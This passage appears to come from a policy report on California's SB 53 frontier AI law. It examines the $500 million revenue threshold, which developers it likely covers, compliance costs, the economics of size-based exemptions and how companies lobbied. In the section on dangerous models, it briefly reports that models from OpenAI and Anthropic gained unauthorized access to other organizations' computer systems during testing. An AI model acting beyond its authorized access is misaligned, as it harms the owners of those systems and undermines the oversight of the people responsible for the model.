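Changing the thresholds requires new legislation, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade legislators, and Orrick warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with training techniques.

Even a quick legislative response would be slow compared with AI development. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026, and an ordinary bill they pass in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. At the rates given earlier, the largest training runs grow about thirteenfold in that time, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by more than half. Over the same period, 3% annual inflation reduces the real value of $500 million by less than 5%.

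## Which developers fall on each side of the $500 million line

The revenue test changes a company's duties only if the company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year. It is hard to tell which companies meet both conditions, because AI developers rarely publish their training compute and private ones rarely publish their accounts.

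### Compute estimates and published frameworks

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Epoch AI's public list had only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. One forecast had expected far more models above 10^26, about 30 by the start of 2027. CSIS concludes that in practice SB 53 covers only OpenAI and xAI. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney also counts three models, though its summary of the law still includes a power for the Attorney General to redefine "large developer", which is not in the enacted version.

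This is almost certainly too narrow, because Epoch AI can list a model only if it knows enough to estimate the compute. Anthropic has no model among the three, yet it behaves like a company in the heavier tier. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it described the bill as one for "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". On December 19, 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, although Anthropic loosely describes this as a requirement for "frontier AI developers". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying.

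Two other companies have in effect put themselves in the same tier. xAI (2025) published a framework, dated December 30, that it says complies with SB 53. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 and identifies it as the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. OpenAI already had a more general safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it had published in 2023. That policy does not depend on a legal compute threshold, whereas the new one covers models that pass California's threshold or the European Union's lower one.

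A published safety policy is weak evidence that a company passes either test, because many developers wrote theirs for other reasons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but also Magic, a start-up that builds coding models.

Microsoft's policy offers a slightly better clue. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to the policy every six months, but since February 2026 it has promised to do so at least every twelve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these policies, quotes Microsoft's explanation that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". This may refer to California's SB 53, which requires a yearly review, but it could equally refer to the European rules.

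### A table of likely positions

The biggest companies' revenue is much easier to establish than their compute. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, each take in more than $100 billion a year. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). CSIS puts OpenAI's expected annual revenue in the billions.

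News reports about younger labs usually give a run rate, which is the revenue from a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a full year. The law counts what the company actually took in during a calendar year. SpaceX's AI unit earned $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, for example, which is a run rate of about $3.3 billion. That quarter will count towards xAI's status in 2027, while its status in 2026 depends on 2025. (CSIS dates the start of SB 53 to January 2027, but that is New York's date.)

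The table gives each developer's likely status under California's law in 2026. "Large" means a large frontier developer.

| Developer | Largest known or estimated training run | 2025 revenue, with affiliates | Likely status | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, above 10^26 | Billions of dollars | Large | High |
| xAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4, above 10^26 | $18.67 billion, counting SpaceX | Large | High |
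| Anthropic | No public figure, but the company acts as if covered | Above $500 million, judging by its run rate | Large | High |
| Google | Gemini Ultra, about 5 × 10^25 in 2023; newer models unclear | Over $100 billion | Probably large | Medium |
| Meta | None above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list | Over $100 billion | Probably large | Medium |
| Microsoft, Amazon | None above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list | Over $100 billion each | Large if they pass the compute test | Low on compute, high on revenue |
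| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI | None above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list | Probably far below $500 million | Lighter duties or none | Low on compute, medium on revenue |
| Mistral | None above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list | Probably below $500 million | Probably no duties | Low |
| DeepSeek | R1, about 3.3 × 10^24 for pretraining | Unclear; a related hedge fund may count | Probably no duties | Medium |
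| Moonshot | None above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list | Unclear | Probably no duties | Low |
| Xiaomi | None above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list | Tens of billions, mostly from phones and other devices | Large if it passes the compute test | Low on compute, high on revenue |

Compute is the only real uncertainty for the companies with the most revenue. Microsoft, Amazon or Xiaomi would enter the heavier tier as soon as it began a training run above 10^26 operations. It is also unclear how California would enforce its law against Chinese developers with no office in the state. None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese.

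### Anthropic and the preceding-year rule

If SB 53 had taken effect on January 1, 2025, a year earlier than it did, Anthropic's status that year would have depended on its 2024 revenue. Anthropic has said that its revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by August.

A company can end a year with a run rate of $1 billion and have taken in less than $500 million during it. If the run rate grows at a steady percentage from *a* to *b* over a year, revenue for the year is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). When *b* is $1 billion, revenue is below $500 million if the run rate grew by a factor of more than about 4.9. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described growth of roughly tenfold in 2024, from about $100 million. The formula then gives revenue of about $391 million for the year. The real growth was surely less smooth than the formula assumes,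 but it would have had to come quite early in the year to push the total above $500 million.

Anthropic would probably have stayed in the lighter tier for the whole of 2025, even though by August its sales were running at ten times the threshold. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A safety framework is supposed to explain judgments like this. Anthropic had already published one voluntarily, but under this imagined version of the law it could have withdrawn or departed from it without penalty.

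Which developers the law covers depends on where legislators set the threshold. Revenue of $391 million would easily have passed the $100 million threshold in the July 2025 draft. In September the legislature raised the threshold to $500 million, which would have excluded one of the leading developers only months earlier.

Which side of the line a developer falls on also depends on who counts as its affiliate. Amazon and Google had both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and if either had controlled it, that investor's revenue would have put Anthropic over $500 million. But both held minority stakes, so a court would probably not have treated them as affiliates.

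The lag made no difference for Anthropic. Even if its run rate had stayed at $1 billion throughout 2025, it would have taken in $500 million by the end of June, so it passed the revenue test in time for the law to take effect on January 1, 2026. The lag may matter for the next lab that grows this fast, depending on when the growth happens.

### xAI and the affiliate rule

xAI's position depends much more on which revenue counts. The narrowest measure would be what people pay for Grok, its chatbot. Social Media Today reports that the company has about 1.9 million paying Grok subscribers. They would each have to pay an average of about $22 a month for a full year to bring in $500 million. xAI also sells access to developers, and some people get Grok through a paid subscription to the social network X, so it is hard to say exactly what Grok earns. By this measure alone, xAI could plausibly be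 on either side of the line.

However, the company's AI unit also includes X, and the unit had $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). That is more than six times the threshold. The unit also made an operating loss of $6.35 billion, but this doesn't affect the revenue test.

SpaceX's other businesses raise the total to $18.67 billion, including $11.4 billion from its connectivity business, mainly the Starlink satellite internet service. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* dates the acquisition of xAI to February 2026. The statute doesn't specify whether the previous year's revenue of a company that becomes an affiliate in February counts toward the threshold. This hardly matters for xAI, which would exceed $500 million without SpaceX, but it could matter a lot for a start-up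 that a large corporation buys mid-year.

If the law had applied at the start of 2025, the affiliate rule would have had a bigger effect on xAI. Grok 3, one of the three models on Epoch AI's list, came out that February, while xAI and X were still separate companies. xAI was less than two years old and had only recently begun to sell anything. On its own, it would probably have exceeded the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, and so had only the lighter duties.

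But the statute counts companies under common control, and Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X. Social Media Today puts X's advertising revenue at $4.4 billion in 2022, the year he bought it. X's sales would have had to fall by almost 90% for the two companies' combined revenue to be below $500 million. Musk also ran SpaceX and held most of its voting power. Counting the revenue of either X or SpaceX would have made xAI a large frontier developer.

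Counting affiliates' revenue shows that xAI had access to far more money than its own sales suggested, but regulators can't use Starlink's subscriber numbers to judge Grok 3's abilities.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to count only AI revenue would be harder to apply to xAI. Someone would have to decide whether X's advertising revenue counts as AI revenue, since an algorithm chooses what users see.

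DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same controlling owner, so the fund's income would count towards DeepSeek's revenue total. That could move DeepSeek across the $500 million line, but its duties would change only if it also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### Labs with a lot of money and few sales

The revenue test is most likely to benefit labs that can pay for a very large training run before they have many customers. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI had each raised at least $2 billion by the end of 2025. At the illustrative price of $139 million for 10^26 operations, $2 billion would pay for about 14 runs of that size. Much of the money goes on staff and experiments, but each lab could afford one such run.

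Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, has said it will not sell anything until it has built a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to this, it could exceed 10^26 operations many times over and never reach the $500 million revenue threshold. It would also owe no transparency report until it deployed a model. Thinking Machines Lab has sold a service for fine-tuning other developers' open models, and that work may never bring its own training compute near 10^26 operations.

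Reflection AI wants to build frontier models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model if it finds a serious problem, as it could with a closed model. Reflection could release an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations without first publishing a safety framework or a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, if its revenue the year before was $500 million or less.

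Reflection may not need that much compute, though. If the lab used the design of DeepSeek's R1 and trained on twice as much text, pretraining would still take less than a tenth of 10^26 operations. It would then probably have no duties under either law, whatever its revenue.

The three models above 10^26 on Epoch AI's list, as CSIS reports it, come from OpenAI and xAI, which both have revenue above $500 million. The list therefore identifies no developer that passes the compute test but fails the revenue test. But it omits Anthropic, so it could easily omit a secretive start-up too, and it is uncertain whether the revenue test exempts anyone from the heavier duties today. If it doesn't, only the compute test is sparing small firms from those duties for now.

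### Whether the more dangerous models come from larger companies

In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. The list offers a small test of whether revenue and capability go together. Based on 2024 revenue, six of these companies would have exceeded the $500 million threshold: Alibaba, Google, Meta and Tencent by a huge margin, OpenAI comfortably, and xAI through its affiliates. Anthropic would probably have fallen below it, and DeepSeek might have too, depending on how much its affiliated hedge fund earned.

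Revenue was a fairly good guide to who was building the leading models, though eight examples are too few to support a strong conclusion. The link makes sense, since giant companies can pay for research and a good model attracts customers. But those customers arrive after the model does, which is why Anthropic, which was growing very quickly, is the clearest exception.

The compute threshold does worse on the same list, at least on public evidence. Epoch AI puts only one of the eight models, Grok 3, above 10^26 operations. Alibaba's QwQ-32B has about 32 billion weights, so by the rule of thumb it would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, roughly 35 times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain R1. Although Alibaba is one of the largest companies in the world and the state's own advisers considered QwQ-32B a frontier model, Alibaba would have had no duties under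 SB 53 because of it.

The most alarming abilities of 2026 also appeared first at large developers. CSIS describes how Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, then briefly considered requiring government review of such models before release.

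Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic, both well above the revenue threshold, disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during testing. These incidents somewhat support concentrating the heavier duties on large developers, particularly the duty to report to the state on risks from internal use, because the harm did not depend on anyone buying the model.

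The companies that test and disclose the most will appear to have the most incidents. Suppose a large developer and a small one have the same number of incidents, but the large one detects and discloses 80% of them and the small one only 10%. The public will hear about eight incidents from the large developer for every one from the small one. Large developers also run many more copies of their models, which gives the models more chances to do something dangerous. This makes the risk higher in reality, but it results from having a lot of computing power, which a lab with rich investors and no sales can also have.

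The large developers also disclose less than their published frameworks might suggest. Zhu examined twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. About 75% of the meaningful changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. When developers published accounts of their changes, they did not clearly state 64% of the changes and left out 30% entirely. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

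SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no public account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a particular test. The revised framework replaces that limit with a general commitment to judge whether each risk is acceptable (xAI, 2026). Whether xAI broke the law depends on what counts as a material modification, which the statute doesn't define. Either way, a company's revenue can put it in the tier with heavier obligations without making its safety commitments any firmer.

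Two other estimates indicate how long the large developers stay ahead. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, which is close to Mozilla's estimate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months. Its estimate is more relevant to these laws because general test scores may not reflect how well a model can carry out an attack.

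A lead of that length makes the heavier duties somewhat useful as an early warning. Large developers normally submit summaries of internal-use risks every quarter, so California should receive at least one, and perhaps two, before open models catch up. The state could use them to strengthen defenses before the ability spreads.

Once the open models catch up, the revenue test becomes much less useful, because developers that reach the same ability with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no duties, whatever their revenue. This would apply to Xiaomi and Alibaba, which have very large revenue, as well as to Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are much younger companies.

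## How the revenue line divides costs between large and small firms

The revenue test also determines which developers pay for the heavier duties. A lab with $501 million in sales and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has to write a safety framework, follow it and send risk summaries to the state, but a lab with $499 million in sales and the same training compute doesn't. Someone who sees no link between revenue and danger could still defend this difference, because the same duties are a greater burden on a small company than on a large one.

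### Fixed costs and small developers

Most of the work in the heavier tier is a fixed cost, which doesn't grow with sales. A developer writes one framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. It must also report on each new model, so its costs rise with the number of models it releases, but not with what they earn. A large company can spread these costs over far more sales. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* reviews the research on regulatory costs and finds economies of scale in compliance, particularly where the costs are fixed.

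A law that imposes the same fixed cost on every company gives the leading ones an advantage over newcomers. Chilson, who opposes SB 53, accepts in *More on SB 53* that this is a practical argument for exempting small firms. The exemption arguably keeps the law from becoming "a moat for incumbents", and it could encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs.

The leading labs also had less new work to do to comply. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. For a company that already tests its models and publishes the results, the only added costs are the extra filings and the legal risk, while a new company has to build the whole program.

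People on both sides of the debate have described these costs without giving figures. Chilson calls compliance programs on this scale expensive, and the trade groups that wrote to the committee complained of "significant costs". To illustrate how the burden differs between large and small firms, suppose the heavier duties cost a developer $2 million a year, enough for six specialists at $250,000 each and $500,000 of work by lawyers and outside evaluators.

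| Compared with | Amount | Share taken by a $2 million program |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the threshold | $500 million | 0.4% |
| Annual revenue of a small lab | $20 million | 10% |
| One large training run | $100 million | 2% |
| A run of 10^26 operations after computing prices fall 30% a year for five years | $23 million | About 9% |
| A well-funded start-up's investment | $2 billion | 0.1% |

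The 10% figure is probably the wrong one for these laws, although it makes the exemption look essential. Comparing costs with revenue makes sense for a restaurant or a machine shop, which pays its bills from sales. But a lab with $20 million in revenue can't fund a $100 million training run from sales, so it must have another source of money, which it can also use for compliance. For a lab with no sales, the percentage is infinite, even if the lab has $2 billion in the bank.

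Comparing the cost of these duties with the cost of the training run is a better way to judge whether they would deter a developer, because the developer takes them on only when it starts a run above 10^26 operations. At 2% of the run's cost, they probably wouldn't. Their share of the full development cost is even lower, since the developer also pays for researchers, data and failed experiments.

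This makes the burden argument weak today, but much cheaper computing would strengthen it. A start-up that can train above 10^26 operations for $23 million may have little money to spare, and a $2 million program would add about 9% to the price of the run. The exemption is therefore most useful when the revenue test works best as a hedge.

Small labs may be shorter of staff than of money. A lab of 30 people that assigns six of them to compliance gives up a fifth of its workforce, while a lab of 3,000 that assigns six gives up 0.2%. Investors can't easily solve this by providing more money if few people know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The lab could hire outside evaluators, but its own researchers would still have to explain the model to them and fix the problems they found. For a well-funded start-up with few employees, limited staff is a much better argument for the exemption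 than low revenue.

If five or ten more states write their own definitions, as Reason Foundation fears, each one will add a fixed cost, and the total will burden small firms most. New York's law closely matches California's, which reduces this problem. But New York also charges large frontier developers to fund its regulator, so each developer that the revenue test exempts may increase the charge for the others.

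### Chilson's objections to a sharp line

Chilson argues that economists generally dislike such thresholds because they impose different costs on companies doing the same thing. An exempt company can then take business from a better one that has to comply. But the size of the distortion depends on the cost, and $2 million a year would not give an exempt lab much of an advantage over a rival with $600 million in sales.

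He also objects to the cliff at $500 million, where one more dollar of revenue brings all the heavier duties at once. Companies may slow their growth to avoid it, and then fewer of them become large enough to challenge the leaders. A law could add the duties in smaller steps, as the FRONTIER Act would with its three tiers, but each step would create a smaller cliff.

His warning that large companies might hand the regulated work to exempt firms is harder to assess. In the earlier example, a retailer pays an independent lab $200 million to train a model. Avoiding a $2 million program would save the retailer only 1% of the contract, which is a poor reason to give up control of the work. But the retailer might care more about avoiding fines and public scrutiny, which the $2 million doesn't include.

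Large companies outside AI face the opposite problem, because the revenue test counts their ordinary business. The bank described earlier, which wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would pay about $167 million for computing at the illustrative price. A $2 million program adds 1.2% to that. A start-up doing the same run would not have to pay for the program, so SB 53 slightly discourages the bank from building its own model.

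Chilson doubts this will change many decisions, since he expects such companies to license models anyway. But he predicts that California will try to regulate the licensees too if licensing becomes common.

### When exempting small firms makes sense

Economists can state the case for an exemption precisely. Say that regulation costs a firm *K* dollars a year plus *k* for each unit it produces, and that it reduces the harm from each unit from *h*<sub>N</sub> to *h*<sub>R</sub>. If the firm would produce *q* units either way, regulating it is worthwhile when

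(*h*<sub>N</sub> − *h*<sub>R</sub> − *k*) × *q* > *K*.

Only the left side grows with output, so as long as the part in brackets is positive, regulation costs more than the harm it prevents when a firm's output is below *K* / (*h*<sub>N</sub> − *h*<sub>R</sub> − *k*). With output measured in dollars of sales and *K* set at $2 million, California's $500 million threshold would be exactly right if the heavier duties prevented 0.4 cents of harm per dollar of sales, after subtracting *k*.

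However, firms may change their output to avoid the rules. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models an industry whose firms differ in productivity. The regulator can't observe productivity, so it regulates every firm whose output exceeds a fixed line. The most productive firms grow well past the line and comply, and the least productive stay below it because they have no reason to grow. Firms in between stop exactly at the line, because producing slightly more would add very little profit but would impose the whole fixed cost of complying, plus an extra cost on every unit they already make.

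Kaplow shows that society can gain when firms hold back like this. Consider a firm that is indifferent between complying at a larger size and stopping at the line. If it stops, it saves exactly as much in compliance costs as it gives up in profit, so only the harm to other people changes. That harm is *h*<sub>R</sub> × *q*<sub>R</sub> if the firm complies and produces *q*<sub>R</sub> units, and *h*<sub>N</sub> × *q*<sub>E</sub> if it stops at the line, *q*<sub>E</sub>.

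For example, regulation might halve the harm per unit from $2 to $1. A firm that would make 1,000 units under regulation then causes $1,000 of harm. If the line is at 400 units, the firm can avoid regulation by shrinking to 400, where it causes $800 of harm. If the line is at 700 units and the firm shrinks to 700, it causes $1,400 of harm, and society would have been better off if the firm had grown and complied.

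The same cancellation means that high compliance costs don't in themselves justify a higher line. They affect which firms are on the margin, which can make the best line either higher or lower. In some cases the best policy has no exemption at all, however expensive compliance is. So even if we had a reliable estimate that SB 53 costs each developer $20 million a year, we could not tell from that alone whether its $500 million line is too low. Greater harm from unregulated output, by contrast, favors a lower line.

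In the model, harm rises with output, which is a reasonable assumption for a factory's pollution. The assumption fits SB 53 poorly, because a thief could steal the weights of an AI model that has never had a customer. If the danger doesn't depend on sales, no level of sales makes regulation worthwhile by itself. The duties are worth their cost when they prevent more than $2 million a year in expected harm from one developer. To do that, they would have to reduce the yearly probability of a $1 billion catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, or that of a $100 billion catastrophe by more than 0.002 percentage points.

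Those numbers are the same for a start-up with no sales as for OpenAI. If the duties reduce the risk by less than this, they aren't worth the cost for developers of any size, which is roughly what Chilson believes. Defending an exemption based on revenue requires a further claim about small developers. Perhaps their models are safer or reach fewer people, or perhaps diverting their few researchers to compliance loses progress worth much more than $2 million.

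Kaplow notes that small firms can be more dangerous because fines and lawsuits may not deter a firm that couldn't pay them and has little reputation to lose. A lab with $50 million could not compensate the victims of a $1 billion disaster. Economists often use this problem to argue for regulating companies before they cause harm, but the argument often applies best to the companies that lawmakers exempt.

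### Evidence from French employers and American banks

France provides the best-known test of whether companies stay small to avoid regulation. A firm there with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and report on its labor contracts every month. It also pays more to dismiss ten or more people at once. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies these rules using tax records for 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main results concern roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

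The number of firms in an economy normally falls as firm size increases, following a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France, the line breaks at 50 employees. There are more firms than expected just below 50 and fewer just above it, and then the line resumes at a lower level.

That lower level helps identify the kind of cost the rules impose. A fixed cost alone would cause crowding below the threshold and a gap above it, but not a lasting drop in the number of larger firms. A cost that rises with each worker makes all the larger firms somewhat smaller, which matches the records. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules have the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labor.

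The rules cause an estimated total loss of 3.4% of GDP. The loss would be only 1.3% if wages could adjust freely, but French wages can't easily fall when employers want fewer workers, so unemployment rises instead. Workers lose most, and large firms lose somewhat. Small firms gain because they don't have to follow the rules and can hire workers more cheaply.

Banks respond to thresholds too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposes more rules on banks whose assets pass certain amounts. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, infer the cost of these rules from how banks keep their assets just below those amounts. According to a Columbia Business School summary, they used 19 years of bank reports and looked at thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion.

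The inferred costs are substantial, but significantly lower than those banks report. This gap is a good reason for caution about any figure an AI company gives for the cost of SB 53. A company benefits from a high estimate if it wants weaker rules, and from a low one if it has endorsed the law. If a company says compliance is very expensive but makes no effort to avoid it, its behavior is better evidence of the cost than its statement.

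An older banking rule resembles California's two tiers more closely. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in the poorer areas they serve. From 1995, regulators gave banks below $250 million in assets a streamlined examination and larger banks a fuller one. In a presentation on the reform, Cespedes reports significant crowding of banks at the $250 million line from 1996 to 2004. So companies may limit their growth to stay in the lower tier even when that tier still has some duties.

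Some critics believe that thresholds also cause mergers. ICLE, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, argues that banks near a threshold slow their growth, split up their operations or merge to spread the fixed costs over more assets. Merging would not help an AI lab escape the heavier tier, because the affiliate rule would count the buyer's revenue. A lab already in that tier could share a compliance team by merging, but $2 million a year is tiny compared with a deal worth billions.

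The most relevant evidence may concern financial disclosure, since SB 53 is largely a disclosure law. Kaplow cites research showing that some American companies stayed small to avoid stricter reporting rules under securities law. Another study he cites found that these companies' reports were worse than those of companies moderately above the size cutoff for those rules. An exempt AI lab might likewise publish less useful information than a slightly larger one, even if both could produce the same information.

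### Whether an AI lab would stop at $500 million

A French manufacturer with 49 workers gains little profit by hiring one more. The fiftieth worker brings an additional expense equal to 2.3% of labor costs, on top of the wages. That is slightly more than one worker's wages, so stopping at 49 can make sense. An AI lab that could grow from $400 million to $1.2 billion in sales has much more to lose by limiting its growth. Stopping at $500 million would mean turning away $700 million in sales to save perhaps $2 million.

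If a lab keeps a share *m* of each extra dollar of sales as profit, and the heavier duties cost *C* a year, it gains by holding sales at $500 million only if they would otherwise have been less than $500 million + *C*/*m*. If the duties cost $2 million a year and the lab keeps half of each extra dollar, that limit is $504 million.

A fast-growing lab is unlikely to have revenue between $500 million and $504 million in its first year above the threshold. If its revenue multiplies by *g* each year, its revenue that year will be between $500 million and *g* times that. The table assumes that revenue is evenly distributed on a log scale across this range, so for a lab that triples its revenue each year, the chance of landing below $504 million is ln(504/500) / ln(3), or 0.7%.

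| Yearly cost of the heavier duties | Sales at which holding back pays | Chance for a firm growing 10% a year | Chance for a firm tripling its sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $500 million to $504 million | 8% | 0.7% |
| $20 million | $500 million to $540 million | 81% | 7% |
| $100 million | $500 million to $700 million | 100% | 31% |

These figures probably overstate the temptation, because customers who can't buy from one lab may go to another and never return. Investors also tend to punish a start-up that stops growing. Chilson's worry about stunted growth is therefore weak for the labs most likely to challenge the leaders. It would be more serious if the duties cost much more than $2 million, or if growth in the AI industry slowed to the pace of ordinary businesses.

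The costs could be higher if the duties delayed a product, since releasing a model a month late might cost a lab more than a year of paperwork. But neither state requires official approval before a release, and a lab that plans its tests in advance can finish most of the work while preparing the release.

Delaying revenue is a more realistic tactic than refusing it. A lab that expects to take in $510 million in 2027 could ask a customer to start a $15 million contract in January instead of December. It would lose hardly any money and stay in the lighter tier throughout 2028. This works only for a lab that finishes the year close to the line, and usually only once if sales are growing quickly.

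The French estimate of lost GDP doesn't apply to SB 53. It depends on rules that affect thousands of employers and change wages across a country, whereas only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations. SB 53's costs also come mainly from writing documents and running tests, so unlike the costs of the French rules, they increase little as a company grows past the revenue threshold.

### What exempt developers still pay

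Labs in the lighter tier still have some compliance costs. The transparency report should add very little, because its seven required items can go into the documentation that a lab publishes with a new model anyway. If the lab leaves something out for security or to protect a trade secret, it has to describe the reason and keep the full version for five years. Labs also have to report incidents, which takes work only if one occurs.

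California's whistleblower rules could be more expensive. They cover only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, but Chilson, who says he isn't a labor lawyer, fears they will act as a "layoff shield" for those employees at developers of any size. A covered employee who expects to lose their job could report a danger and then ask a court to stop the dismissal. The employee would only need to show reasonable cause, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. A dispute over one employee can take up a much larger share of a small company's time than of a large one's.

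Developers in the heavier tier also have to worry about lawsuits and fines. Chilson expects lawyers to seek the records from California's anonymous reporting channel. Companies must tell their boards about the reports every quarter, so investors could use the records to argue that directors knew about a problem and ignored it. The trade groups objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be paperwork errors and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. A $1 million fine would equal half the yearly cost of the illustrative program.

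An exempt lab might also lose customers because it publishes less. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the one whose developer has published a safety framework, or its lawyers may insist on one. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a similar argument from Newsom's Working Group, that disclosing and verifying safety practices makes companies that fall short easier to spot and gives every company more reason to follow good practice.

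The lab can fix this by publishing a framework voluntarily, as the coding start-up Magic did. If enough buyers treat a missing framework as a bad sign, careful labs will publish, and the exemption will mainly benefit labs that have something to hide or whose customers don't ask. But most people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot probably don't read safety frameworks, so the pressure would come from big business customers and governments. The exemption may therefore save little for a lab that sells to them.

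A voluntary framework also gives a skeptical buyer less assurance, because a small lab could promise the same tests as a large rival and then skip them without facing the law's fines. A buyer who wants a firmer guarantee would have to write the promises into a contract.

Developers were hard to compare even before SB 53. The committee noted that the reports published with models vary so much in detail that one model can look safer than another when it isn't. SB 53 may improve large developers' reports while a small lab still publishes one page listing its model's languages and intended uses. Some readers will take the shorter report as a sign of danger, and others may assume the model has no risks because none are listed.

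### How companies lobbied over the line

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support for SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis. Anthropic's letter backed the exemption for smaller companies. It also argued that without the law, labs might cut back their safety work to compete, and that the law would put them on equal terms.

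Anthropic had a commercial interest in this outcome, since it was already paying for much of the work and the law would make its largest rivals pay too. But a company that wanted to use regulation against newcomers would be unlikely to ask legislators to exempt them. The exemption makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's support as an attempt to shut out competition, although it doesn't help rivals with revenue above $500 million.

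All nine registered opponents were business or trade associations, and four of them said they would drop their opposition if legislators changed the bill. Three of those four, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wrote the joint letter against judging developers by size. CCIA represents Google, Amazon and Meta, whose revenues are all above the threshold. Such companies are better off under a law that covers all developers than under one that exempts their smaller competitors.

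That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the Working Group had made the same argument. But the trade groups also wanted lower penalties, less frequent reports and fewer whistleblower rules, so they were not simply asking California to extend the bill's duties for large developers to small ones. A broader law with weaker duties would have cost their biggest members less and covered more small firms.

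A few small AI companies also supported the bill, including Elicit, which makes a research assistant. The bill would have affected them little if they only built on other developers' models. The labs with the most to gain from the revenue line, such as Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI, are not among the supporters or opponents on the committee's list. The list may not show every group's final position, since the last amendments had appeared only days earlier and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update theirs.
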